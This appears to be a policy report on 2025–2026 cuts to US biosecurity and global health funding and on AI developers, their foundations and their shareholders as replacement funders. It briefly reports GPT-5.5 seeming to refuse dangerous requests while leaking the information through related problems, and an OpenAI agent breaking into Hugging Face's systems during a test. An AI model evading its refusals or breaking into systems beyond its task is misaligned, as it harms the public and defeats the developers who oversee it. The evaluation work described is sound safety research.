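The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to save money and return the agency to its core work on epidemics. In October it sent roughly 1,300 more dismissal notices, then withdrew about 700 of them almost immediately. Reversals like this can also make others reluctant to work with the agency. Devex's *US budget matters Congress steps in for global health* quotes Barbara Marston, a retired CDC malaria official: "Who would choose to work with somebody who might be there and might not?"

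CDC also lost work because its malaria division had depended on USAID, another government agency, much as a nonprofit depends on a keystone funder. Christopher Braden, who was running CDC's center for emerging infections, told a conference in November 2026 that USAID had provided half of CDC's funding for malaria control. Without that money, he had dismantled the division for malaria and parasitic diseases (Davis 2026, *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities*). CDC kept a core malaria group and moved some laboratory work elsewhere, but it lost many of its specialists.

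In 2022, Congress created a pandemic office in the White House to coordinate the agencies that deal with outbreaks. Its staff left in the first months of the new administration, which appears to have given no public reason for leaving the office nearly empty. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned in July 2025. The office cost very little, but no donor could replace it, because only the president can authorize someone to settle a dispute between the CDC and the Pentagon.

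On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that its biomedical development agency, BARDA, would wind down work on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Three months earlier, HHS had canceled a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

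The $500 million figure overstates what existing recipients lost, because it seems to include proposals that BARDA rejected before signing a contract. BARDA also let some contracts in their final stages finish. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. This is a weak reason for leaving the technology. COVID-19 vaccines gave only modest and short-lived protection against infection, but they protected well against severe illness and death. Companies can also design mRNA vaccines quickly, which would be a major advantage in a new pandemic.

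The order on pathogen research is harder to count as a cut to biosecurity. On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The term refers to experiments that could make a germ more harmful or contagious, with serious consequences for society. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blames lax oversight under President Biden and warns that such research could cause widespread deaths. Many biosecurity specialists share that fear, and Sloan's program had supported work on the same problem two decades earlier.

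The suspension probably reached further than some of its supporters wanted. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended more than 40 awards, and an NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. The order covers experiments that make a germ resistant to useful drugs, which may explain why so many tuberculosis projects were affected.

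Trump had given officials 120 days to write the new policy, so it was due in early September 2025. The White House approved it on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A laboratory could have spent more than a year without knowing whether it would be allowed to resume an experiment.

### What courts and Congress restored

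Courts were most useful to organizations seeking payment for work they had already done. When the administration ended most USAID awards, the government still owed more than $1 billion for work finished before the funding freeze. A federal judge ordered it to pay. Chief Justice John Roberts briefly paused the order, but the Supreme Court let it stand in March 2025 by a 5–4 vote.

The courts did much less to restore canceled future work. KFF describes the legal remedy for the aid cuts as limited. Researchers in the United States did somewhat better. NIH ended more than 2,500 grants and at least $3.2 billion in funding between March and June 2025, but federal judges ordered it to reverse some of those cuts, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review.

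Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration proposed for 2026. The administration wanted to cut CDC's budget from about $9.2 billion to $4.3 billion and NIH's from $46.8 billion to $27.9 billion, but Congress kept both close to their old levels, according to figures from ASPPH, an association of public health schools. The law that Trump signed on February 3, 2026, provided $9.4 billion for the State Department's main global health account, 6% less than the year before. It also required the administration to spend at least the listed amount on each program, which earlier laws had not done, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026).

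US funding for global health security, which helps poorer countries prevent and detect outbreaks, fell from $1.25 billion in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2026. These budgets alone suggest that the United States withdrew very little.

Congress only sets the amount of funding. The White House budget office then releases the money to an agency, the agency commits it by signing awards, and recipients get paid last. Any money the agency has not committed by a set date expires. Congress initially kept the budget for the main global health account at its 2024 level in fiscal year 2025, but spending from the account fell by 31%, to $7.47 billion, by the Center for Global Development's calculation.

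In 2025 the administration persuaded Congress to cancel $500 million for global health. It then asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money expired before lawmakers could act, a tactic known as a pocket rescission. The Supreme Court found that the groups challenging it probably had no right to sue, and never decided whether the tactic was legal (Executive Watch, 2026, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*).

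In April 2026 the budget office set aside $2 billion of older global health money, more than half of the roughly $3.5 billion then in the account, for the costs of closing USAID. Partners In Health's *Congress Funded Global Health* (2026) argues that closing costs could not explain the sum, since USAID had already closed almost all of its canceled awards. Partners In Health is a medical charity that campaigns for such aid, but senators had made a similar complaint. In an August 26 letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), members of Congress warned that more than $3 billion for global health could expire at the end of September.

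Trump used a second pocket rescission that September, but most of the nearly $1 billion came from programs for refugees and unaccompanied children, according to PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026). It is unclear how much of the global health money expired anyway.

The FY 2027 budget was still uncertain in late 2026. The administration had requested $5.1 billion for the main global health account (KFF, *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, 2026), while a House committee proposed $8.9 billion (KFF, *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State*, 2026). A Senate committee released its bill in November. A nonprofit planning its year will learn little from the final figure, even a generous one, about when money might arrive.

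### Ebola and the new federal programs

The US government restored some of the money in response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that became public in mid-May 2026. In June the budget office returned about $547 million to global health from the fund for closing USAID. The government also pledged $50 million toward vaccines and treatments for this strain through CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines for epidemic diseases. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the United States had funded its response at least as quickly as in earlier outbreaks.

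This comparison favors the administration, but it leaves out the time before an outbreak is detected. Partners In Health says the virus had spread for months before anyone noticed, partly because US aid to the country fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025. That is plausible, though most of that aid did not pay for disease detection, and nobody appears to have shown that the canceled programs would have found this outbreak sooner. The administration's strategy aims to detect dangerous outbreaks within seven days and begin responding within 72 hours after that. If Partners In Health is right about the delay, the new system missed the seven-day target by a wide margin.

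New federal work on AI and biology has replaced very little of what the government cut. Under the July 2026 research policy, a White House group will monitor developments where the two fields meet, but it comes with no announced grants. Purely computational research stays eligible for federal funding unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

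Trump's 2025 order also called for stronger screening of DNA orders, one of the few areas where the administration's plans clearly overlap with the work of AI-biosecurity organizations. But the known awards are small. One year of NIST's agreements for testing AI models and the State Department's funding offer for safeguards total at most $7 million, or 1.4% of the value of the mRNA projects, and they fund different work from those projects.

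### Effects on nonprofits and universities

Johns Hopkins University's president told staff on March 5, 2025, that the university had lost more than $800 million in USAID grants, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Hopkins programs forced to close as Trump administration ends USAID grants* (2025). The losses affected its global health nonprofit Jhpiego, a communication center and the medical school. The university then announced more than 2,000 job cuts, most of them abroad. The president did not name its Center for Health Security, which works on AI and biological risks, among the affected units.

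The cuts did reach biosecurity work elsewhere. Tufts University reports that the USAID cancellations affected 12 of its projects, including one to prevent animal diseases such as Ebola and bird flu from spreading to people. BARDA ended a contract with Emory University, and HHS restructured vaccine collaborations involving the Access to Advanced Health Institute, a nonprofit in Seattle, and the University of Texas Medical Branch. HHS did not say how much each of the three lost.

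CEPI received $100 million from the United States in 2024, then lost its American contract. But according to KFF, the United States had supplied only about 6% of all the money CEPI had ever received, so other governments and foundations could keep it running. USAID's smaller partners rarely had so many other donors.

The aid group CARE lost $165 million in federal funding, about 18% of its yearly income, and laid off 850 of its 7,400 staff by October 2025, according to Healthbeat's *‘Going down the drain’* (2025). Chemonics, a company that managed medical supplies for USAID, furloughed 750 people, or about 63% of its US workforce, within weeks of the freeze, as Devex's *Tallying the health sector job losses caused by USAID upheaval* reports. Chemonics relied on regular payment for completed work, so even a two-month delay was dangerous.

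Such delays also stopped work that cost very little. Some USAID partners could no longer pay to transport samples to a laboratory, or for the phones of people tracing the contacts of infected patients. These expenses may be only a few thousand dollars a month, but if no one transports the samples, laboratories can't test them.

Few AI-biosecurity organizations seem to have lost much directly, because they had received little federal money. SecureBio even became a federal supplier in August 2025, the month HHS announced the mRNA cuts. The indirect effect may be larger, because university teams and charities that lost federal awards have good reason to approach the few private donors interested in biological threats.

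### Who stepped in

In early 2025, former USAID staff started Project Resource Optimization, the best-known private effort to rescue canceled projects. The team examined the projects and recommended the most cost-effective ones to donors. By that autumn, donors had given more than $110 million to about 80 projects. This was fast, given that the team had to check whether each project still had staff and supplies.

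The donors' $110 million equaled 0.9% of the $12.7 billion in canceled health awards, or 0.4% of the $27.7 billion in all canceled USAID awards. Donors replaced a somewhat larger share of the actual loss, because many awards would have run for several years and some of the money may never have been available. But even if only a tenth of the $12.7 billion would have gone out in 2025, donors would have replaced less than 9% of that amount.

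Most of the rescued projects provided immediate help, such as treatment for malnutrition or malaria. Outbreak detection was at a disadvantage on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness, whatever its long-term value, because a donor can estimate how many children a clinic will save this year, but a laboratory monitoring for new viruses may find nothing for a decade. There appear to be no published results from any similar rescue of biosecurity projects.

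Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2026, but the increase was not replacement funding. Its team had made detecting unknown pathogens a lower priority, so a Ugandan laboratory that had lost USAID support would probably have found little to apply for in that year's call.

The largest identifiable replacement came from the US government, which released $547 million for global health in June 2026, about five times what donors gave through Project Resource Optimization. The release came about 17 months after the freeze, and only after an outbreak had made the need obvious.

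### Public and private money compared

Coefficient Giving gave about $150 million to biosecurity in the first eight months of 2026, which is a rough measure of what private donors can do. The table compares this with several of the federal sums. Those sums overlap and cover different periods, so they should not be added together.

| Federal money | Amount | Multiple of $150 million |
|---|---|---|
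| Drop in the yearly budget for global health security, 2024 to 2026 | $150 million | 1 |
| BARDA's mRNA projects, over several years | Nearly $500 million | About 3 |
| USAID's spending on laboratories and outbreak readiness in 2023 | About $900 million | 6 |
| Drop in spending from the main global health account, 2024 to 2025 | $3.4 billion | About 23 |
| Canceled USAID health awards, over several years | $12.7 billion | About 85 |

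The USAID figure for 2023 comes from The Boston Globe's *How foreign aid cuts are setting the stage for future outbreaks*. The multiples are a little too high because Coefficient Giving's total does not cover the full year or include other donors. The last two rows also include much work on HIV, malaria, and maternal and child health, which biosecurity donors would not have tried to replace.

Even with both problems accounted for, the first row is discouraging. Congress cut one budget line by 12%, which most people would call modest, but the cut was as large as everything the field's biggest private donor gave in most of a record year. Donors can't replace a government's spending on outbreaks, even if they all agree to try and they choose well what to fund.

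Donors might still provide bridge funding. Congress restored most of the health security budget about a year after the freeze, so a donor who spent perhaps $2 million to keep a ten-person laboratory together for that year could have saved a team that took a decade to build. But nobody knew in early 2025 whether Congress would act, and the budget office was still withholding money in the summer of 2026. A sensible bridge grant would probably have had to last two years, and some grants would have gone to teams whose federal funding never returned.

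Donors can also pay people to argue for public money and to track where it goes. CSIS's *A New Era in Health Security* called on Congress and the administration to protect these programs. If $1 million spent on such work made the government even one percentage point more likely to spend another $150 million, it would add $1.5 million in public funding on average. Nobody has measured the effect, and Congress may have restored the money for unrelated reasons.

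Trying to fill the gap directly would also take money from organizations that have no other source of funding. Replacing 5% of what USAID spent on laboratories and outbreak readiness would cost $45 million a year, slightly more than the four specialist biosecurity funders in the 2024 estimate gave to the whole field.

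## AI companies as payers for biological risk work

AI developers have begun to pay for biological risk work. They need specialists to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI and the foundation that controls it also support defenses against outbreaks. Only some of this support can replace a foundation grant that a nonprofit has lost, because several contributions aren't cash or don't go to nonprofits.

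| Form | Who decides | Cash? | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for testing a model | The company | Yes | The company hires another tester next time |
| Credits and model access | The company | No | The company may withdraw them at any time |
| Investment in a start-up | The company, often with other investors | Yes, in exchange for shares | The company declines to invest again |
| Corporate grant | The company | Partly | The project finishes |
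| Industry-wide fund | The fund's manager | Yes | The companies stop adding money |
| Foundation that controls the company | The foundation's board | Yes | The board declines to renew |

### Testing fees, credits and investments

AI developers typically pay SecureBio's costs when its AI team tests their models. OpenAI did so for an assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio also helped develop several tests that Anthropic used on its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to *SecureBio*, an online summary of the group's part in those evaluations. One test measured whether the model could design pieces of a virus that DNA sellers' checks would miss. Deloitte and Signature Science worked with SecureBio on another, so a developer that fell out with SecureBio would have other testers available.

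Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish what it pays for such tests. Demand for them should grow as models get better at biology. But a fee covers a specified job, much like a government contract, and developers don't have to buy respirators or policy papers before releasing a model.

OpenAI gives credits and access through several programs. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published that May, offers developers of biodefense tools sponsored access to the model and help launching their products. Fourth Eon Bio, which also has a grant from Sentinel Bio, planned to test the model for screening DNA orders. OpenAI also gave access to CEPI, the vaccine coalition, and was working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.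 Nonprofits in any country can apply.

A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out the conditions for this kind of access, including monitoring and "the ability to narrow or revoke access as circumstances change." These conditions are sensible for a model that might also help an attacker. But a nonprofit that built its screening tool around GPT-Rosalind could lose the tool if OpenAI changed its policy, even if the nonprofit had done nothing wrong.

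OpenAI has also invested in biodefense start-ups. It led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio in November 2025 (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI's Strategic Investments in Biodefense*). It was also one of several investors in a $30 million round for Valthos. Charities have no shares to sell, so equity investment can't replace the grants they receive. The start-ups may hire specialists who would otherwise leave the field, but they may also hire others away from nonprofits that are doing well.

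### Corporate grants and the AI Safety Fund

The grants OpenAI makes as a company are small. In August 2026 it chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 responses to an open call (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits.

In one of the projects, NTI's biosecurity program will examine whether the law allows countries to share sensitive information about AI's biological abilities and risks, then design a basic system for sharing it. NTI staff told Scientific American that different countries' rules leave laboratories and AI developers unsure what they may discuss. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that NTI's share of the cash is unknown. It also says that each recipient can get up to $1 million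 in credits, but this seems to be a mistake, since Semafor and OpenAI both give that figure for all 14 recipients combined.

The Council on Strategic Risks won another of the grants, to train national security professionals in AI safety. Neither group will get much financial security from its award, because the projects last six months. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* asked applicants for a list of outputs and a budget covering staff, data and computing, so the money is for specified projects.

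The companies' main joint effort is the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up the fund with several philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It paid for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems that come up in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. It also paid the consultancy Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

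In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 more grants worth just over $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. At least three funded biological work, at SecureBio, the California Institute of Technology and the British company Faculty AI. If all 11 grants were equal, those three would total about $1.4 million.

The forum and Sentinel Bio have also paid for an experiment in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with either an AI model or only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts decides whether and when to publish the results. This arrangement is a useful precedent because it keeps sensitive findings from attackers without letting the companies suppress unfavorable results.

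So the companies can pay jointly for work that might embarrass them, but they have not paid much. The fund had a little over $10 million in total for biology, cybersecurity and other AI research. Coefficient Giving gave about 15 times as much to biosecurity alone in the first eight months of 2026. The fund has made two rounds of grants and is now spending what remains, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

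Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have announced large cash grants of their own to biosecurity nonprofits. Their known support is mostly the joint fund (to which Google contributed), Anthropic's work with outside testers, and in-kind support for the British AI Biosecurity Lab. Anthropic's founders and staff may eventually give far more from their own shares.

### The OpenAI Foundation

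OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Associated Press (2025) reported that its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but that the nonprofit's board is still the highest authority. A public benefit corporation has a social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company, and the two have almost the same directors.

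The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks of AI. It gave no timetable at first, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. Its first target came in March 2026, when its chair wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum also covers medical research, jobs and community groups, so only a fraction will go to safety of any kind, and a smaller fraction to biosecurity.

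Biosecurity belongs to the AI Resilience program, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba left the company to run. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants by mid-2026. He listed "bio-resilience" as one of four areas, along with cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. An equal split would give biology about $33 million, but the foundation has not said how it will divide the money.

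It has also been slow to name recipients. Zaremba promised to name them soon, but on October 1 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still showed his essay as the program's latest news. The medical program has been more open. It announced its first $100 million in April, and in September *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

The largest known biosecurity grant is public because its recipient, SecureBio, announced it around August 2026. SecureBio said the foundation had given its outbreak-detection team $17.2 million, five times what Open Philanthropy had recommended for that work in February 2025. The team aims within a year to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting usable results from fourteen days to three. It will also collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

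Most of the extra speed should come from better transport, automation and data processing. SecureBio's laboratory could already handle more than 80 samples a week, but it had been processing far fewer because sequencing supplies cost so much, a problem computing credits would not have solved.

The grant comes close to replacement funding. Zaremba wants to favor defenses that work against any pathogen, and he mentions early detection and cleaner indoor air. These overlap with the sequencing and far-UVC work that Coefficient Giving made a lower priority in 2026. If Coefficient Giving had left these areas altogether, the best organizations in them would now have somewhere else to apply. DNA screening might also qualify, since Zaremba wants to make it harder for attackers to get materials. Policy work fits his description less well.

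SecureBio has gained a second large funder but still depends heavily on one. The OpenAI Foundation now supplies about 80% of the combined total of its new grant and the 2025 grants from Good Ventures and Tallinn, so SecureBio's effective number of donors has risen only from about 1.4 to 1.5. These figures are rough because the grants cover different periods. SecureBio will probably be running a larger operation when the new grant ends, and few other funders could give it $17 million.

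### Why developers might owe the money

The case for making AI developers pay resembles the principle in environmental law that polluters should pay for the damage they cause. A company that releases a model with strong biological skills keeps the revenue, while everyone shares the added danger of an outbreak. In SecureBio's tests, leading models now outscore every expert the group has tested in that expert's own field. If the danger requires better detection and more stockpiled masks, it seems unfair for taxpayers, or a donor who made his money from Facebook, to pay for them.

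Charging developers could also change their behavior. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million but add $150 million in expected harm to the public. The developer would gain from the release even though the public would lose more. If the developer had to pay for the expected harm, it would hold the model back until the cost of safeguards plus the remaining expected harm was below $100 million.

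The voluntary payments made so far give developers hardly any such incentive, because the amount doesn't depend on how dangerous their models are. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are valuable, but they don't make the company bear the cost of its risks. They cost the company nothing because they come from a stake that the foundation already owns, and the company's profit is the same whether the foundation pays for outbreak detection or Alzheimer's research.

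Developers are responsible for only part of the problem. Pandemics occurred long before AI, and the chance of a deliberate one also depends on DNA sellers, laboratories and governments. The argument supports a contribution from developers, perhaps a large one for work such as model testing that exists only because of their products. It does not justify governments spending less on ordinary outbreak detection.

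Some people who worry about AI would prefer that developers keep their money and stop making models better at biology. They fear that a company will point to its grants when critics ask for a bigger sacrifice, such as delaying a release. They also fear that it might relax its own safeguards because it believes outside defenses are strong. The risk of relaxed safeguards looks small for now, because faster detection would limit an attack only after people had caught the disease, and developers have legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards. The concern about deflecting critics is harder to dismiss, because a company can publicize a grant at no extra cost.

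### When the payer is also the one being judged

An organization that tests AI models may have to tell the public that its funder's product is dangerous. Even if the funder never threatens anyone, staff who fear losing next year's grant may soften a sentence or leave out a doubtful result, like the researchers Habryka worried about, and probably think they are being fair.

SecureBio has tried to guard against this. Its AI and detection teams have separate leaders, budgets and goals. The foundation's grant can pay only for detection, and its terms do not limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish.

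SecureBio faced a test of these rules in April 2026, when its AI team assessed GPT-5.5 at OpenAI's expense. The group had by then been negotiating the foundation grant for months. On several sets of questions, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then gave away the information by solving a closely related problem. The team published this finding while the grant was undecided, and SecureBio still received it.

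This is good evidence that neither side had made silence a condition. It is weaker evidence about the future, because it is one case and the detection team had no $17.2 million program to lose at the time. Even with separate budgets, the teams still have some interests in common because they share a name and a parent organization.

Other nonprofits have chosen different rules, which Transformer compared in March 2026. METR, which tests whether advanced models are dangerous, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. METR said it had usually been stricter in practice, and had turned down donations to stay impartial and be seen as impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's abilities and growth, accepts money from large AI companies.

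The difference makes some sense. METR's conclusions can bear directly on whether a company should release a model, so even a suspicion of bias would damage its work. Much of Epoch AI's work is estimates and trends that involve no accusations. But Epoch AI also publishes benchmark scores, which companies use to compete for customers, so its independence matters too.

Rules about employees' donations vary even more. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate money and also personal gifts from employees of leading AI developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, had no published policy on such gifts. FAR.AI's position matters because it leads the consortium that helps the European Commission monitor biological and other risks from AI.

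An organization that follows a strict rule against industry money has to replace that money, and in biosecurity that often means turning to Coefficient Giving. It may then depend less on the AI companies but more on Good Ventures. The companies also keep some influence, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. A developer that dislikes METR's findings can't cut METR's grant, but it can deny METR early access to its next model.

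Whether an AI-biosecurity organization should take money from AI companies probably depends on its work. A group that makes respirators or detects outbreaks can take it with little danger to the public, because its results seldom embarrass an AI developer. A group that mainly judges the safety of particular models should refuse the developers' grants if it can afford to. SecureBio does both kinds of work, so it has to rely on keeping the two teams separate internally, and it would be safer to put them in different organizations.

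### What credits can't buy

Credits free up cash only when they replace planned spending on computing. Suppose a nonprofit spends $2 million a year, $100,000 of it on AI models. If OpenAI gives it $500,000 in credits, the gift frees at most $100,000 for salaries and rent. The other $400,000 may pay for useful extra analysis, but the group could still run out of cash and close with most of its credits unspent.

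Credits also cost the giver less than their face value, since a company usually sells access to its models for more than it costs to run them. OpenAI's credits work only with OpenAI's models, so a group may choose a worse tool because it is free.

Credits can still be useful. NTI plans to use them to label large amounts of information, which would be slow by hand. A company that gives staff time or early access to a model may be giving something a foundation couldn't buy. But a grantee that has lost general operating support should ask a developer for cash first. An average award from OpenAI's August round would pay for perhaps half a year of one researcher's time. Among payers connected with AI developers, only the OpenAI Foundation is known to have given cash on the scale of a large foundation grant.

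### Changing priorities

A company can also lose interest in biology while still giving generously. In March 2026, Taylor listed young people, biosecurity and model safety as the first areas for AI Resilience. By the time of Zaremba's essay a few months later, cybersecurity had become a fourth. The change may have been wise, but biology now shares a budget with three other areas.

OpenAI itself moved even further toward cybersecurity. In September it promised $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help for organizations that run essential services, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Two months earlier, during a test, one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident may not have prompted the promise, since the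 concern about cyberattacks was real and not limited to OpenAI. But companies have a reason to spend on whatever problem the public blames them for, and that will often not be biology.

Foundations also stop funding work, as MacArthur and Good Ventures did, but a company has additional reasons to stop, such as a bad quarter, a new chief executive or a merger. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't depend on quarterly profits in the same way, but nearly all its wealth seems to be in one company's shares.

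### Levies and arm's-length funds

The usual answer to these problems is to let developers pay without letting them choose the recipients. The AI Safety Fund began this way. The companies put in money, and the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit with no AI models to defend, ran the fund independently (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. Nobody seems to have planned to weaken the fund's independence, but that independence had depended on one small organization staying open.

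A government can play the same part. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It awarded £27 million to 60 projects in its first round (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI promised $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. A researcher who has criticized OpenAI can apply to the institute rather than to OpenAI. A similar fund for biological risks would suit model testing especially well.

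But in both cases the companies gave voluntarily, and they can decline to give again. If the fund's managers support a harsh critic of the companies, they may have to justify the grant to them when the money runs low. One large payment at the start would prevent this. A $200 million endowment that spent 5% a year could give away about $10 million annually for decades, whatever the companies later thought of its grantees.

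A levy would go further by making payment compulsory. A 0.1% levy on developers with combined annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, nearly three times SecureBio's grant. A company could not punish a critic by withdrawing its money, and paying would not put it at a disadvantage because its rivals would have to pay too. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who discussed the conflicts of interest with Transformer, thinks AI companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without mechanisms that hold the whole industry accountable. A levy would at least apply to every company under the government's jurisdiction.

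A levy on AI companies would be harder to design well. If it were based on revenue, a company would be charged as heavily for translation software as for a model that can plan experiments, so the levy would do little to discourage dangerous models. A levy based on a model's biological capabilities would create better incentives, but it would also give developers a financial reason to dispute test scores or hide what their models can do. Foreign developers of free, downloadable models might pay nothing.

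Money from a levy would also pass through a government, which could spend it on its own laboratories or cut the program in a later budget. Nonprofits would gain most if the law gave the money to an independent board and required the board to make grants to outside groups, including some for general operating support. No country appears to have adopted such a levy for AI and biology, so an organization that loses its main funder can't yet plan on one.

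## Donations from AI-company shares

Founders and employees of AI companies have promised to give away far more than their companies have spent on biological risk work. Nearly all of this wealth is still in shares, and most of it is years away from funding any work. The largest promises come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Even a small part of the promised money could replace Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, but none of it is yet meant for that purpose.

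### How a share becomes a grant

AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which usually vest over several years. Employees gain full ownership of the shares in stages, and those who leave early lose any shares that haven't vested.

Anthropic employees can pledge some of their shares to charity, and the company matches these pledges with shares of its own. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Class N shares generally turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so a charity should get the normal price. The match costs Anthropic no cash, but it leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.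 Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors a non-cash expense for its giving.

Donated shares often go into a donor-advised fund. The employee gives them up permanently and can take a tax deduction that year, but recommends grants later. The donor therefore has no tax reason to recommend grants quickly, and US law requires no minimum annual payout.

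A stock-market listing gives the shares a public price and many buyers. Insiders usually have to wait to sell, because they agree to a lock-up meant to stop a rush of sales from pushing the price down. A donor-advised fund that received shares before the listing will generally have to wait too. When the lock-up ends, the fund can sell the shares and grant the cash.

Suppose a longer-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares at $83 each. With the match, charity gets 40,000 shares, worth $3.32 million. If the price has fallen to $60 by the time the fund can sell, it receives $2.4 million. The employee then recommends $200,000 a year to a DNA-screening group, which would use up the account in about twelve years if the money earned nothing. The employee can't take the money back, but could switch to malaria nets after the first year because the screening group has no claim to it.

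### Anthropic's listing and its three channels

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including 147 million under an option for the banks that managed the sale (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $93.5 billion, almost all of it for Anthropic's own use, mainly computing. Donations will come from shares that Anthropic, its employees and its founders set aside.

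The first channel is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total at the end of June. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. If the baseline is $83 a share, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50. The original shares would then be worth about $105 billion and the new ones about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could double the fund's value.

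Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, and that Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving. A private foundation in the United States has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would be $3.7 billion on assets of $74 billion. Anthropic's fund has no such duty, and Anthropic still effectively controls its shares, though it has ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving.

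The board that decides whether to add shares is unusual because a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic elects four of its seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That may protect the fund from shareholders who want to keep it small. Anthropic has promised to publish more in the coming months about how it will govern the fund.

Employees are the second channel. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in the matching program. TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of around $95, they had pledged $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

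Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their personal shares. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The nearly $80 billion estimate used an earlier private share price. At $83 a share, the pledge is worth $112 billion, or an average of $16 billion per founder. But in its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom.

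The founders can keep their promise without losing control of the company. A special share gives them a combined 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. To keep a say in how that vote is used, a founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing.

The table shows how much each channel depends on the share price. The employee and match figures are rough because they are scaled from TechCrunch's estimate.

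| Channel | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (close on November 23) | At $111.50 (first trade) |
|---|---|---|---|
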